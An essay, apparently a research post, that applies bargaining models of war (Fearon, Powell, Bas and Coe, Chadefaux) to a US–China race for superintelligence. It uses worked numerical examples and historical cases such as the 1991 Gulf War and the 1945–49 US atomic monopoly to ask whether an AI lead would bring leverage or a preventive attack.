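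Governments also have to guess whether a shift will come at all. In Bas and Coe's model, each side acquires a new weapon by chance, and war is more likely when the shift is expected to be large, probable and lasting. Because states act on expectations, one may attack to prevent a shift that would never have happened. In the example, suppose p will either rise to 0.9 or stay at 0.5. The rival fights if it thinks the rise is more than about 21% likely when the leader makes the final offers, or more than about 93% likely when the rival makes them.

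Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied what happens when the rising state can choose whether to invest in a new weapon. If the rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war may deter it. If the rival can't, in Bas and Coe's summary, the rising state sometimes invests in secret and the rival sometimes attacks on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was partly meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A rival can observe only part of an AI project, because satellite images can reveal a data centre but not a better algorithm.

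### Sabotage as a cheaper substitute for war

A rival that fears a shift in power can try to make it smaller without starting a war. The political scientist Peter Schram uses the term *hassling* for low-level conflict that slows the other side's rise enough to make a preventive war unnecessary. In a footnote, Bas and Coe say whether a state prefers a limited attack depends on what the attack would achieve relative to the losses and effort involved. It would probably do less damage than a war, but the attacker might have to repeat it.

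Suppose in the example that the leader makes the final offers and sabotage keeps p at 0.55 instead of 0.81. The rival's later share is then 0.3, so peace is worth up to 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.37 to the rival before the cost of the sabotage. If the rival carries out one operation that costs it 0.1 this year, its average falls by only 0.01 and it prefers sabotage to war. If it has to spend 0.05 every year, its average falls to 0.32 and it prefers war.

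The leader may also prefer being sabotaged to fighting. Not counting the damage from sabotage, it would average about 0.63 in the example, compared with 0.35 from war. This gives it a reason not to escalate, though a government that has just lost a data centre might still prefer to fight.

Sabotage under MAIM is meant to deter, so it has to persuade the leader to stop. Hassling can work even if the leader never backs down, as long as it keeps reducing the lead. Critics of MAIM who doubt that threats would stop a determined leader therefore haven't shown that hassling would fail. Their other objection, that sabotage would only delay an AI project, is a more serious problem for hassling. A delay only postpones the shift in power, and the rival will face the same choice when it ends unless it has used the time to catch up.

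Stealing the leader's models might be the least destructive way for the rival to limit the shift in power. Katzke and Futerman point out that if China can steal American research, it can keep pace and the lead is worth little, but if it can't, it has more reason to use force. They add that the tightest security would probably require putting the whole project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack. Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down the laboratories would protect the lead, but it would also remove one of China's less violent ways to respond.

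### Bargaining over future power

Chadefaux asks why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future power. In his model, the two sides bargain over the weapons and other resources that decide who would win a war, as well as over the thing in dispute. He proves that they then never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would have been. The rising state has made itself too weak to demand much later, so it doesn't have to promise to be generous.

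In the example, the leader gains from such a deal and the rival loses nothing. If p is heading for 0.81 and the leader makes the final offers, the two sides go to war and the leader gets 0.35. If the leader accepts a limit that keeps p at 0.5, it can get 0.65, and the rival still gets as much as it would by fighting.

States have made deals of this kind. Chadefaux cites the Soviet withdrawal of missiles from Cuba before they became operational, the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and demilitarised zones. He also mentions the French government's order of 30 July 1914 to pull its troops back ten kilometres from the German border, but France and Germany were at war within days.

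An AI version might limit each side's computing power, like the fixed ratio that Aschenbrenner described to Patel. To prevent an attack, the limit would have to take effect before the shift. The model also assumes that weapons are useful only for fighting. But the same data centre can be used to design both medicines and weapons, so a leader that gave up military power would also give up much of the economic benefit it was racing for. Chadefaux expects such bargaining to be harder when resources have several uses, and when third parties or domestic politics interfere. A limit that the US negotiated with China could affect the balance with Russia, and Congress and the AI companies could resist it.

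Each side would also have to check that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this, relying on a framework by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. In that framework, arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology isn't so embedded in the economy that inspections reveal other secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need unusually large data centres and wouldn't yet be part of the economy.

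Vaynman and Volpe themselves are more pessimistic. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. This might help with drones, but it is less clear that it would with a general model that does both military and civilian work. Katzke and Futerman's answer depends on the largest data centres being separate from ordinary business, but AI companies already use very large ones to train and run commercial products.

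Inspections needn't be perfect if racing is dangerous enough for both sides. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the other state holds back with chance k, then

value of holding back = 10k

value of racing = 2k + (1 − k)

Holding back is the better choice for a government once k, the probability that the other side also holds back, passes about 11%. This threshold assumes that racing alone is worth only 2, because it risks war and losing control of the AI. If a government valued racing alone at 9, k would have to exceed 50%.

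Other RAND work is also divided on how much restraint to expect. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) reports a study finding that the race could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races because it fears that slowing down would benefit the other. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to the model could make cooperation possible. The disagreement is mostly about how much leaders would value winning alone, which nobody has measured.

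### Early concessions and deliberate slowing

Concessions before the shift may not prevent an attack. The example already assumes that the leader gives the rival everything this year, and that still isn't enough if p is going to rise too far. More years of concessions don't solve the problem. Five years of getting everything would be worth 0.41 to the rival, more than fighting today, but the rival could take four years of concessions and then attack in the last year before the shift.

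The rival could instead make the early concession itself. In Powell's model from the previous section, a leader whose demand is refused must either fight or keep what it already has. If each side starts with half and the rival lets the leader's share rise to 0.65 now, the leader can't credibly threaten war until p passes 0.8. The rival keeps 0.35, as much as it could get by fighting today. China might accept this kind of bargain over something the United States could take only by war, such as territory. But the bargain would do little to protect China if American AI let the United States take more without fighting.

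Slowing down can also help, because a lead of a given length means a smaller gap in capability when AI is advancing slowly. Amodei wants to slow down mainly for safety, but if Chinese developers slowed down too, the shift in power would also be more gradual. A pause would reassure the rival less if the leader could end it at any time.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments have to guess at one another's progress, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is also dangerous, because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps may be right that uncertainty causes mistakes, but on Powell's argument, a large, rapid shift in power could give a rival good reason to attack even if the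 rival saw it perfectly clearly. Her proposal therefore helps only if China learns from the race that it has less to fear than it thought.

### How likely is an attack?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would raise the risk of war. They think China might expect that it could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons and still keep the fighting limited. They cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind in AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

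They argue that the United States could race without much risk of war only if at least one of three conditions held:

- China hadn't grasped what superintelligence would mean. But then China wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States could hide how close it was. They consider this unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity, equipment and staff.
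- China thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself. That would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

Fearon, whose theory explains why a rival might attack, doubts that China has much reason to do so. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm China, the United States would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, which would take thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. China could respond to better American sensors with decoys, and to better missile defences by smuggling bombs into the United States or delivering them by sea. Fearon accepts that an AI capable of controlling people's minds would change this, but he considers such an AI fanciful.

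He compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, won by whichever side will accept the greater risk of nuclear war. The United States is vastly stronger than North Korea but hasn't been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. If China could still retaliate, an American lead in AI would give the United States little leverage over anything China considered vital, and China would have much less reason to try to prevent that lead.

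Nuclear weapons also make preventive war more damaging. If war reduced the rival's payoff by 0.4 a year in the example, fighting today would be worth 0.1, which the rival could get by accepting the leader's largest offer for one year. It would then have no reason to fight, however far it expected to fall behind. This argument rules out full-scale war more convincingly than it rules out covert sabotage.

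Even if Fearon is right about the technology, Chinese leaders might not believe it. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. He gives several reasons why China still might not attack. It might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy their work and put it to use faster. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. American nuclear and conventional forces would probably deter large attacks, but small, deniable ones would be harder to deter because the United States might not know whom to punish. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may achieve less.

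Burdette and Demelash, also of RAND, consider preventive war directly in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely overall, but that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one.

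The example shows why a leader might attack. Suppose the leader has reached p = 0.9 but expects the rival to catch up next year, which would return p to 0.5. Fighting now is worth 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 to the leader. With peace, the most it can get is everything this year and 0.65 in each later year, which is worth 0.1 + 0.585 = 0.685, so it fights. A rival that foresees this has another reason to act before the leader pulls ahead. In Bas and Coe's model, too, expecting a later war makes an early one more likely.

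The United States once had a monopoly on a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb. In 1946, while the Soviet Union was working on its own, President Truman wrote a private note about dropping one on Stalin, but he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme. Bas and Coe suggest this was partly because Americans expected the Soviets to take much longer than they did. Other historians emphasise that the United States was unprepared for another war or had moral objections to starting one. If Chinese developers were six or seven months behind, an American government couldn't expect a long monopoly, but China, unlike the Soviet Union in 1946, already has nuclear weapons.

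*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think preventive conflict most likely, and Burdette and his RAND colleagues among those who think it least likely. Patell and Guest note that China might be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it to threaten China's survival. If China gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, it would put the overall danger at 12.5%. That is below the 21% at which the rival fights in the example where the leader makes the final offers. At 70% each, the danger would be 34%, well above that level. Modest changes in what Chinese leaders believe could therefore determine whether China waits or attacks.

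The first attack on an AI project might be part of a war over something else. Mueller notes that either country might hit the other's data centres during a war over Taiwan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

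## Would a rival see that it had lost, and concede?

If China lets the American lead grow, the United States will eventually be able to make its demand. Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate because it will know it can't win. The worked example has so far also assumed that both sides know p, the leader's chance of winning a war. In practice, Chinese leaders would have to estimate p from what they could see and what the Americans told them, and they would have good reason to doubt the Americans.

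### Why a true claim may not be believed

Two governments that both expect to win a war may be unable to agree on a settlement. In Fearon's $100 example, a player who is sure of winning expects $80 from fighting. If both are sure, no split of the $100 can give each of them that much. But Fearon thinks this explanation of war is incomplete. Rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win, so if they disagree, each must know something the other doesn't, such as how well a new weapon works. They could share what they know, agree on the odds and avoid the war.

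He argues that bargaining stops them. A government that seems strong gets better terms, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and its opponent knows this. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

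In the running example, the leader already has 0.5 and war costs each side 0.15. Suppose the rival can't tell whether the leader is far ahead (p = 0.9) or only slightly ahead (p = 0.6). A leader that is far ahead would fight if the rival refused its demand, because war is worth 0.75 to it, more than the 0.5 it already has. A leader that is slightly ahead would get only 0.45 from war, so it would back down, but it can make the same threat.

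If the leader demands 0.75, the rival keeps 0.25 by conceding. If it refuses, it keeps 0.5 against a bluffer but gets −0.05 against a leader that is far ahead (a 10% chance of winning, minus the cost of war). Let k be the chance that the leader is far ahead. The rival should concede only if

0.25 > 0.5(1 − k) − 0.05k

which means that k has to be above about 45%. If the leader demands everything, k has to be above about 91%. A leader that asks for more therefore runs a greater risk of war, even if it really is far ahead. It would like to raise k by announcing its strength, but a bluffer would make the same announcement, so the rival learns nothing from it.

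Proof would raise k, but giving it can use up the advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff, who had better intelligence than the Russians and knew how much his army had improved, thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Fearon points out that the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and that revealing Japan's plan for winning would have made it less likely to work.

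### What China could see

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to AI. Algorithms and unreleased models are already hard to see from outside, and the post predicts that this will become a bigger problem as developers keep their best models private for longer. However, a rival with spies inside the leading project would still know a lot.

Chinese spying could help the United States, because China might believe a stolen test result that it would dismiss in an American speech. Locking down the laboratories, as Aschenbrenner wants, would hide from China the best evidence that it should concede.

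The atomic bomb was much easier to recognise than a superintelligence is likely to be. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that everyone could see what had happened at Hiroshima, and that American and British aircraft detected the 1949 Soviet test by catching radioactive particles in paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe their monopoly was over. According to the essay, the first deployment of a superintelligence will probably produce no comparable evidence, and people may take some time to realise what it is.

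Public test results wouldn't settle the matter either. A benchmark measures how well a model solves a set of problems, such as in mathematics or programming. A Chinese general might conclude from a very high score that the model was clever, but he couldn't work out from it how many American drones would get past his air defences. That also depends on factories, training, and whether American officers trust the software. The Modern War Institute essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to adopt them often mattered more than inventing them. China could therefore accept that American AI was better and still reasonably doubt that it would lose a war.

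A government can make its claims more believable by doing something expensive. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. The 100-gigawatt cluster that Aschenbrenner would use to show China the outcome is a signal of this kind, since a country that wasn't serious about AI wouldn't pay for it. But it would show that the United States was investing heavily in superintelligence, not that the resulting weapons worked.

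The leader could not safely demonstrate weapons that depend on secrecy. If the United States could find Chinese submarines, it could prove this by sending Beijing their positions, but the Chinese navy would then change its routes and look for whatever had revealed them. Shutting down a command network for an hour would show Chinese engineers what to repair. Millions of interceptors would be harder to counter, even after China had seen them. In Aschenbrenner's account, the weapons that might win with a lead of only a few months mostly depend on secrecy, while interceptors and robot armies take longer. A long lead may therefore be easier to prove than a short one, though China would have more time to react while the United States built the factories.

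A defender of his view could answer that a superintelligence would find new weaknesses as quickly as China repaired the old ones, so the United States could stage several demonstrations without running out of weaknesses to exploit. This might work if each was harmless and unmistakable. But China would still have to infer from a few successes that every part of a much larger attack would also succeed, including the destruction of nuclear weapons that the Americans hadn't touched.

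According to the LessWrong post, more shared knowledge about AI would probably reduce the risk of war, but it could also make war more likely if a country became more worried after learning what its rival could do.

### When force is cheap

A rival that knows it is outmatched may still doubt that the leader will fight for long. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain makes this argument in her book *Cheap Threats*, which she summarises in *Cheap Threats Has Arrived* (2016). The United States fights with volunteers, contractors, drones and precision air power, and pays for its wars with borrowed money, so it can start bombing with little sacrifice. A weak state can therefore expect to be bombed and still resist, because even a government that cared little about the dispute would bomb, and such a government would give up once continuing required greater sacrifice.

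As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader would fight to the end, and that a leader this determined would always launch opening strikes. If a leader has much to lose by striking, perhaps only 20% of less determined leaders would do it, and seeing a strike would raise the rival's estimate to 68%. If there is so little to lose that 90% of them would strike, the estimate would rise only to 32%.

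*It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart of the American Credibility Myth* (Pfundstein Chamberlain, 2016) draws its evidence from a set of crises between 1945 and 2007. Whenever a target refused an explicit American demand to change its behavior, the United States carried out its threat. Yet targets gave in to 55% of such threats during the Cold War and only 25% afterwards, when American superiority was much greater.

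These percentages come from just 19 threats. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of the book, Sechser doubts three of the Cold War successes. One is a nuclear threat against China in 1953 that may never have reached Beijing. If those three were failures, the Cold War rate falls to 27%, leaving almost no decline to explain.

Sechser also thinks rivals doubt threats that seem easy to carry out because only the first part of the war would be easy. If all of it were, the United States would have no reason to stop early. In 2011, President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, so Muammar Qaddafi could see exactly how far the United States was willing to go, and he held out against months of air strikes. In the invented example, a technology that made the whole war easy might raise the share of leaders willing to finish it from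 30% to 80%, and the rival would then have to take even an easy opening strike seriously.

Amy Zegart's *Cheap fights, credible threats* gives this view some support. Drones can keep up an attack for a long time, which might convince an enemy that the attacker won't tire. Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that expensive signals were less convincing than theorists had assumed. But these are survey answers, and the officers' governments might act differently when they faced a threat.

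Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, argue that the answer depends on how much damage the target can do. A strong state that moves autonomous weapons to a weak neighbour's border makes a believable threat, because it could attack with little harm to itself. But if the target can seriously damage the strong state's society, war would still hurt the strong state badly, however cheap its drones are. It would then still need to show its determination in older ways, such as stationing soldiers where an attack would kill them.

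AI might let the United States fight the first day of a war against China with few losses, even though China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. An American threat to start such a war would therefore be weak evidence that Washington would accept the risk of finishing it. If AI did remove the danger of nuclear retaliation, the United States could fight the whole war with few losses. China would then find the threat much easier to believe, but only if it knew that its nuclear weapons would no longer work.

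### Iraq, 1990–91

In August 1990, Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the United States assembled a coalition to force it out. Few countries have faced an enemy so clearly stronger. According to *Iraq versus the United States*, a chapter that draws on captured Iraqi records, the American economy was at least 50 times the size of Iraq's, and Iraq could not attack the American homeland. Americans assumed they would win and debated how heavy their losses would be.

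The coalition then spent months moving its forces into the region. According to a chronology on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive, the American and Iraqi foreign ministers met in Geneva on 9 January 1991 without result, and four days later Iraq told the UN secretary-general it wouldn't withdraw. A record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive shows that on 15 January Saddam Hussein and his Revolutionary Command Council discussed the attack they expected. The bombing began on 17 January.

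*Iraq versus the United States* puts the average gap between the two sides' weapons at 12 years, well below the figure in *Situational Awareness*. This would help Aschenbrenner's military argument, because a shorter lead would have been enough for a lopsided victory. But the lead won the war without making Iraq leave Kuwait beforehand, as leverage would have done. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) makes the same distinction, saying that the war became necessary because diplomacy, "including powerful threats of force", had failed.

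One explanation is that Saddam doubted American staying power. Before the war, the Washington Institute, a think tank, reported that he had told his troops "Bush can't do it" and said the United States couldn't absorb 10,000 casualties. Pfundstein, in *Credibility is Not Enough*, the dissertation behind *Cheap Threats*, counts his resistance as support for her theory. But the United States had sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers, which was not a cheap signal. If Saddam doubted American resolve, it was probably because he expected heavy American casualties.

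Both sides can reasonably be optimistic in this way. In Debs's model, a weak state that hopes to survive the first attack is also betting that its enemy will tire of the war. He cites Ukraine in 2022, when Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities and most analysts predicted a quick Russian victory. Two years later the war was still going on. Saddam made a similar bet and lost, but a government in his position can't always know in advance whether the bet will succeed.

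A second explanation is that Saddam feared losing power more than he feared military defeat. *Iraq versus the United States* argues that his main concern was to keep his regime in power, and that he had come to believe Washington was conspiring to destroy it. Withdrawal might have looked as dangerous to him as war, especially if he expected further demands. He could also lose the war and stay in power, as he did. *The Saddam Tapes*, by Woods, Palkki and Stout, reports that he said in 1993 that the war had been "beneficial for us". We can infer little about a leading state's leverage from its chance of winning if the rival government expects to survive defeat.

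The United States also had more than 21,000 nuclear warheads in 1990, while Iraq had none. The captured records show that Iraqi leaders took this arsenal very seriously but judged that Washington was unlikely to use it in a limited war. They were right, and the *Los Angeles Times* had reported in October 1990 that the United States had no plans to do so. An advantage that could destroy the rival gives little leverage if the rival believes the leader won't use it.

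American threats may have worked better as deterrence. In January 1991, Secretary of State James Baker hinted that the United States might answer chemical attacks with nuclear weapons, and Iraq never used its chemical weapons against the coalition. We can't be sure the hint was the reason. Not using a weapon was also a much smaller concession than giving up Kuwait, and Saddam could make it without visibly backing down.

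Bombing did eventually make Saddam talk about withdrawal, but the Washington Institute wrote during the war that this had taken "massive destruction" and that he still attached many conditions. The defeat did not make him easier to threaten later. Pfundstein Chamberlain concludes from the captured records that in 2003 Saddam expected an attack but doubted that the Americans would overthrow him, partly because he had survived their earlier efforts. *Iraq versus the United States* puts more weight on the American demand, arguing that Iraq would have conceded most things but that Washington would accept only regime change.

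### The nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The meeting ended without agreement.

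In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect all countries. No country could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all existing bombs banned and destroyed first, and controls afterwards. That December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

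The Baruch Plan was in one way more generous than Aschenbrenner's deal, because the United States would eventually have given up its own weapon. But it didn't threaten to attack if the Soviet Union refused. The plan's failure is therefore better evidence about what a leading state can get with an offer than about what it can get with a threat.

There are at least four explanations for why the monopoly brought so little, and they have different implications for a larger lead.

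One explanation for why the American atomic monopoly didn't win more Soviet concessions is that the United States had too few bombs, only about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. The government kept the number so secret that President Truman was reportedly shocked in April 1947 to learn how small it was, and publishing it would have weakened the American position. The arsenal grew several times over before 1949 without any matching growth in Soviet concessions, but it may still have been too small. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

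Soviet leaders may also have doubted that the United States would use the bomb. Americans had just fought a world war and were bringing their soldiers home, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but the ones it sent couldn't carry atomic bombs. More bombs would have helped only if they had made Americans more willing to start a war.

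A third explanation is Soviet resolve. Stalin said in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and couldn't decide a war. He can't have thought them unimportant, since he was spending heavily to build his own. But if he believed showing fear would invite more demands, he had reason to look unimpressed however strong the United States became. Fearon's argument also implies this, because a target has as much reason to misrepresent its determination as a leader has to exaggerate its strength.

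Finally, Stalin expected the monopoly to end. His scientists had been working on a crash programme since August 1945, and spies had supplied details of the American design. Accepting permanent controls would have meant giving up the programme to escape a disadvantage that might last only a few years. If this was his main reason for refusing, the United States would have got better terms with a longer monopoly, but might not have with a more powerful bomb that left the expected date of Soviet success unchanged.

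The US nuclear monopoly may still have deterred the Soviet Union. Soviet forces cut the roads and railways to West Berlin but didn't shoot down the aircraft that supplied it. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after the airlift had shown that the blockade wasn't working, so even this concession was due at least as much to the airlift as to the bomb.

### How much weight two cases can bear

Iraq and the Soviet Union disprove the claim that a rival always concedes to an obviously stronger state. They can't show how often rivals concede, because these cases are famous for the failures. A government that gives way before anyone threatens it leaves no crisis to study. Success rates are also a weak measure of leverage, since strong states may fail more often because they ask for more. A state that wins one very large concession in four attempts may have more leverage than a state that wins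 two small ones.

Neither case matches the advantage that Aschenbrenner expects. In 1991, the United States could have destroyed Iraq's government but was fighting to free Kuwait. In the late 1940s, it wanted far-reaching concessions but couldn't be sure of winning a war to get them. A country with superintelligence might have both the power and the larger aim. But neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons at the time, and China does.

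A leader that could disarm China quickly and with few deaths would have an option that neither Truman nor Bush had. It might not need to convince China of anything, since it could just attack. But Aschenbrenner proposes his deal partly to avoid having to win by force.

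## Why would the rival trust the leader's promises?

To accept Aschenbrenner's deal, China would have to believe that the United States would attack if China refused and leave it alone if it agreed. A larger lead makes the threat more credible but the promise less so, because a country that can attack at little risk can make another demand later.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling pointed out that someone who shouts "One more step and I shoot" also promises not to shoot if the other person stops. Without that promise, the other person has no reason to stop. Political scientists call this *assurance*, a promise that a side that complies won't face punishment or further pressure. Schelling thought assurance was fairly easy in deterrence, since a guard who hasn't yet fired is already showing restraint, but it is harder in compellence. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion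 and the Credibility of Assurances*, quote his example of a state that demands a retreat of one mile. The state can hardly show in advance that it won't demand a second mile, unless it has a long record of keeping such promises.

### Does strength weaken the promise?

Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) asks why threats against much weaker countries so often fail. In his model, a target that gives in gains a reputation for doing so, which harms it later. A strong state that knew how large this harm would be could offset it with a side payment or a smaller demand, and the target would comply. But Sechser argues that military strength makes states more likely to underestimate the harm, so they offer too little.

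Sechser illustrates the model with Stalin's demands on Finland in 1939. To protect Leningrad from a German attack, Stalin asked for a naval base at Hankö, a new border in Karelia and several islands. In his later work on coercion, Sechser describes Soviet negotiators pointing to a map and asking again and again, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns saw that the Soviets were trying to find out how much Finland would concede, and refused to cooperate. Stalin could have accepted several Finnish counteroffers, but he didn't believe that Finland would dare to fight. The case fits the model well, but Sechser chose it as an illustration, so it can't show how common such failures are.

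In an experiment in March 2018, Cebul and his colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to imagine themselves as policy advisers in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. China promised peaceful relations if Washington agreed and threatened to harass American forces if it refused. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept a territorial agreement with Vietnam for five years, while others read that China had pressed Vietnam for more since the agreement.

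Chinese superiority raised respondents' belief in the threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered their belief in the promise by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised belief in the promise by about 0.34 points, left belief in the threat unchanged, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. But Chinese superiority also made them less willing to resist, so on balance it still helped the side making the demand.

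Cebul and colleagues warn that this balance could reverse. The typical respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat much more believable. If everyone already expected an attack, more power could only make the promise less believable. Nobody has tested this on Chinese leaders, who might also judge an American promise differently from how Americans judge a Chinese one. But the political scientist Thomas Christensen, whom Cebul and colleagues cite, argues that Mao stopped believing American promises of restraint in October 1950, when American forces crossed into North Korea.

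In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) describes an *assurance dilemma*, in which whatever a state does to make its threat more believable makes its promise less believable. He studies the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme. His book *The Art of Coercion* (2025) adds South Africa, Iraq and Libya, and gives several reasons why a government might expect punishment even if it complies. One threat may cover several demands, so that giving way on one brings no relief. Other countries may be able to punish the government whatever the coercing state promises. A concession may also reveal something that invites new threats.

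Pauly's evidence from Iran is mixed. Iran negotiated the 2015 agreement only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded and the Obama administration had separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about missiles and foreign policy. This supports his theory. But in 2003, with American troops in Iraq, Iran cut back its weapons work although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly stresses that this concession was only partial, yet he counts partial concessions as successes when he sets out the theory. A severe enough threat therefore seems to have worked in that case with very little assurance.

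### When a stronger leader gets less

We can add assurance to the running example. Suppose the leader demands a share x, which leaves the rival 1 − x. Let r be the chance that the leader later makes further demands, and d the loss they would bring. The rival complies only if this is at least as good as fighting:

(1 − x) − r × d ≥ (1 − p) − c_R

With x = 0.6, d = 0.4 and c_R = 0.15, fighting is worth 0.15 to the rival at p = 0.7. If the rival puts r, the chance of further demands, at 50%, complying is worth 0.20, so it complies. At p = 0.8, fighting is worth 0.05, but if the leader's greater strength has raised r to 95%, complying is worth 0.02 and the rival resists. At p = 0.9, fighting is worth −0.05 and complying is worth at least zero even if further demands are certain, so the rival complies.

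| Leader's chance of winning (p) | Value of fighting to the rival | Highest r at which the rival complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 62.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 75% |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 87.5% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.90 | −0.05 | 100% |

Leverage can therefore disappear as the leader gets stronger, then return as the leader gets stronger still. Whether this happens depends on r, the rival's fear of further demands, and the values of r here are assumptions. As p rises, the rival tolerates a higher r because its alternative gets worse. Leverage falls only if r rises faster than that tolerance, by more than 25 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in p. In the survey experiment, fear grew with power, but too slowly to reduce leverage.

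Leverage may also fail to return. At p = 0.9 the rival gives in because it can lose no more to further demands than the 0.4 it has kept. A government that expected those demands to end in its own overthrow might put the loss at 1. It would then comply only if r was below 45%, and that limit would rise to just 55% even if defeat were certain. This assumes the government thinks it could lose the war and stay in power, as Saddam did in 1991. If it expected defeat to lead to its overthrow too, resisting would look much worse.

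### Asking for the means to resist

The example rests on an unstated assumption about d. At p = 0.8, the rival could comply now and fight later if the leader demanded more. Fighting would still be worth 0.05, so the leader couldn't take more than 0.35 of the 0.4 that the rival had kept. Complying would then never be worse than fighting today. The rival can lose the whole 0.4 only if complying has made it weaker. Sechser's reputation costs would give it another reason to resist, since a country that has fought once may face fewer demands from others.

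Some demands weaken the state that accepts them. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications, and Germany occupied Prague the following March. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) treats such disputes as a distinct problem, because what a state concedes affects how well it can bargain afterwards.

When the leader's chance of winning a fight, p, is 0.7, the rival could get 0.15 by fighting. Two different demands might each leave it with 0.4. The first is to give up some fishing grounds. This keeps p at 0.7, so the rival could still get 0.15 by fighting a later demand, and it can safely accept even if it is sure the leader will want more. The second is to close its superintelligence programme, which might raise p to 0.9 and allow the leader to take everything later. The rival should refuse this demand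 if it thinks the chance of losing everything is above 62.5%.

A rival that closed its AI programme would need an extreme degree of trust, because the leader would go on getting stronger without breaking any promise. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. The field would then have made a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the US Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed. If similar progress made China's submarines detectable, China could keep every one of them and still lose the protection they provide. A Chinese government that signed the deal would be relying on American restraint for as long as the gap lasted, including from presidents who hadn't yet taken office.

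China would need to trust the United States less under the fixed ratio of computing power that Aschenbrenner described to Patel than under the complete ban in *The Project*, because the ratio would leave China some ability to respond.

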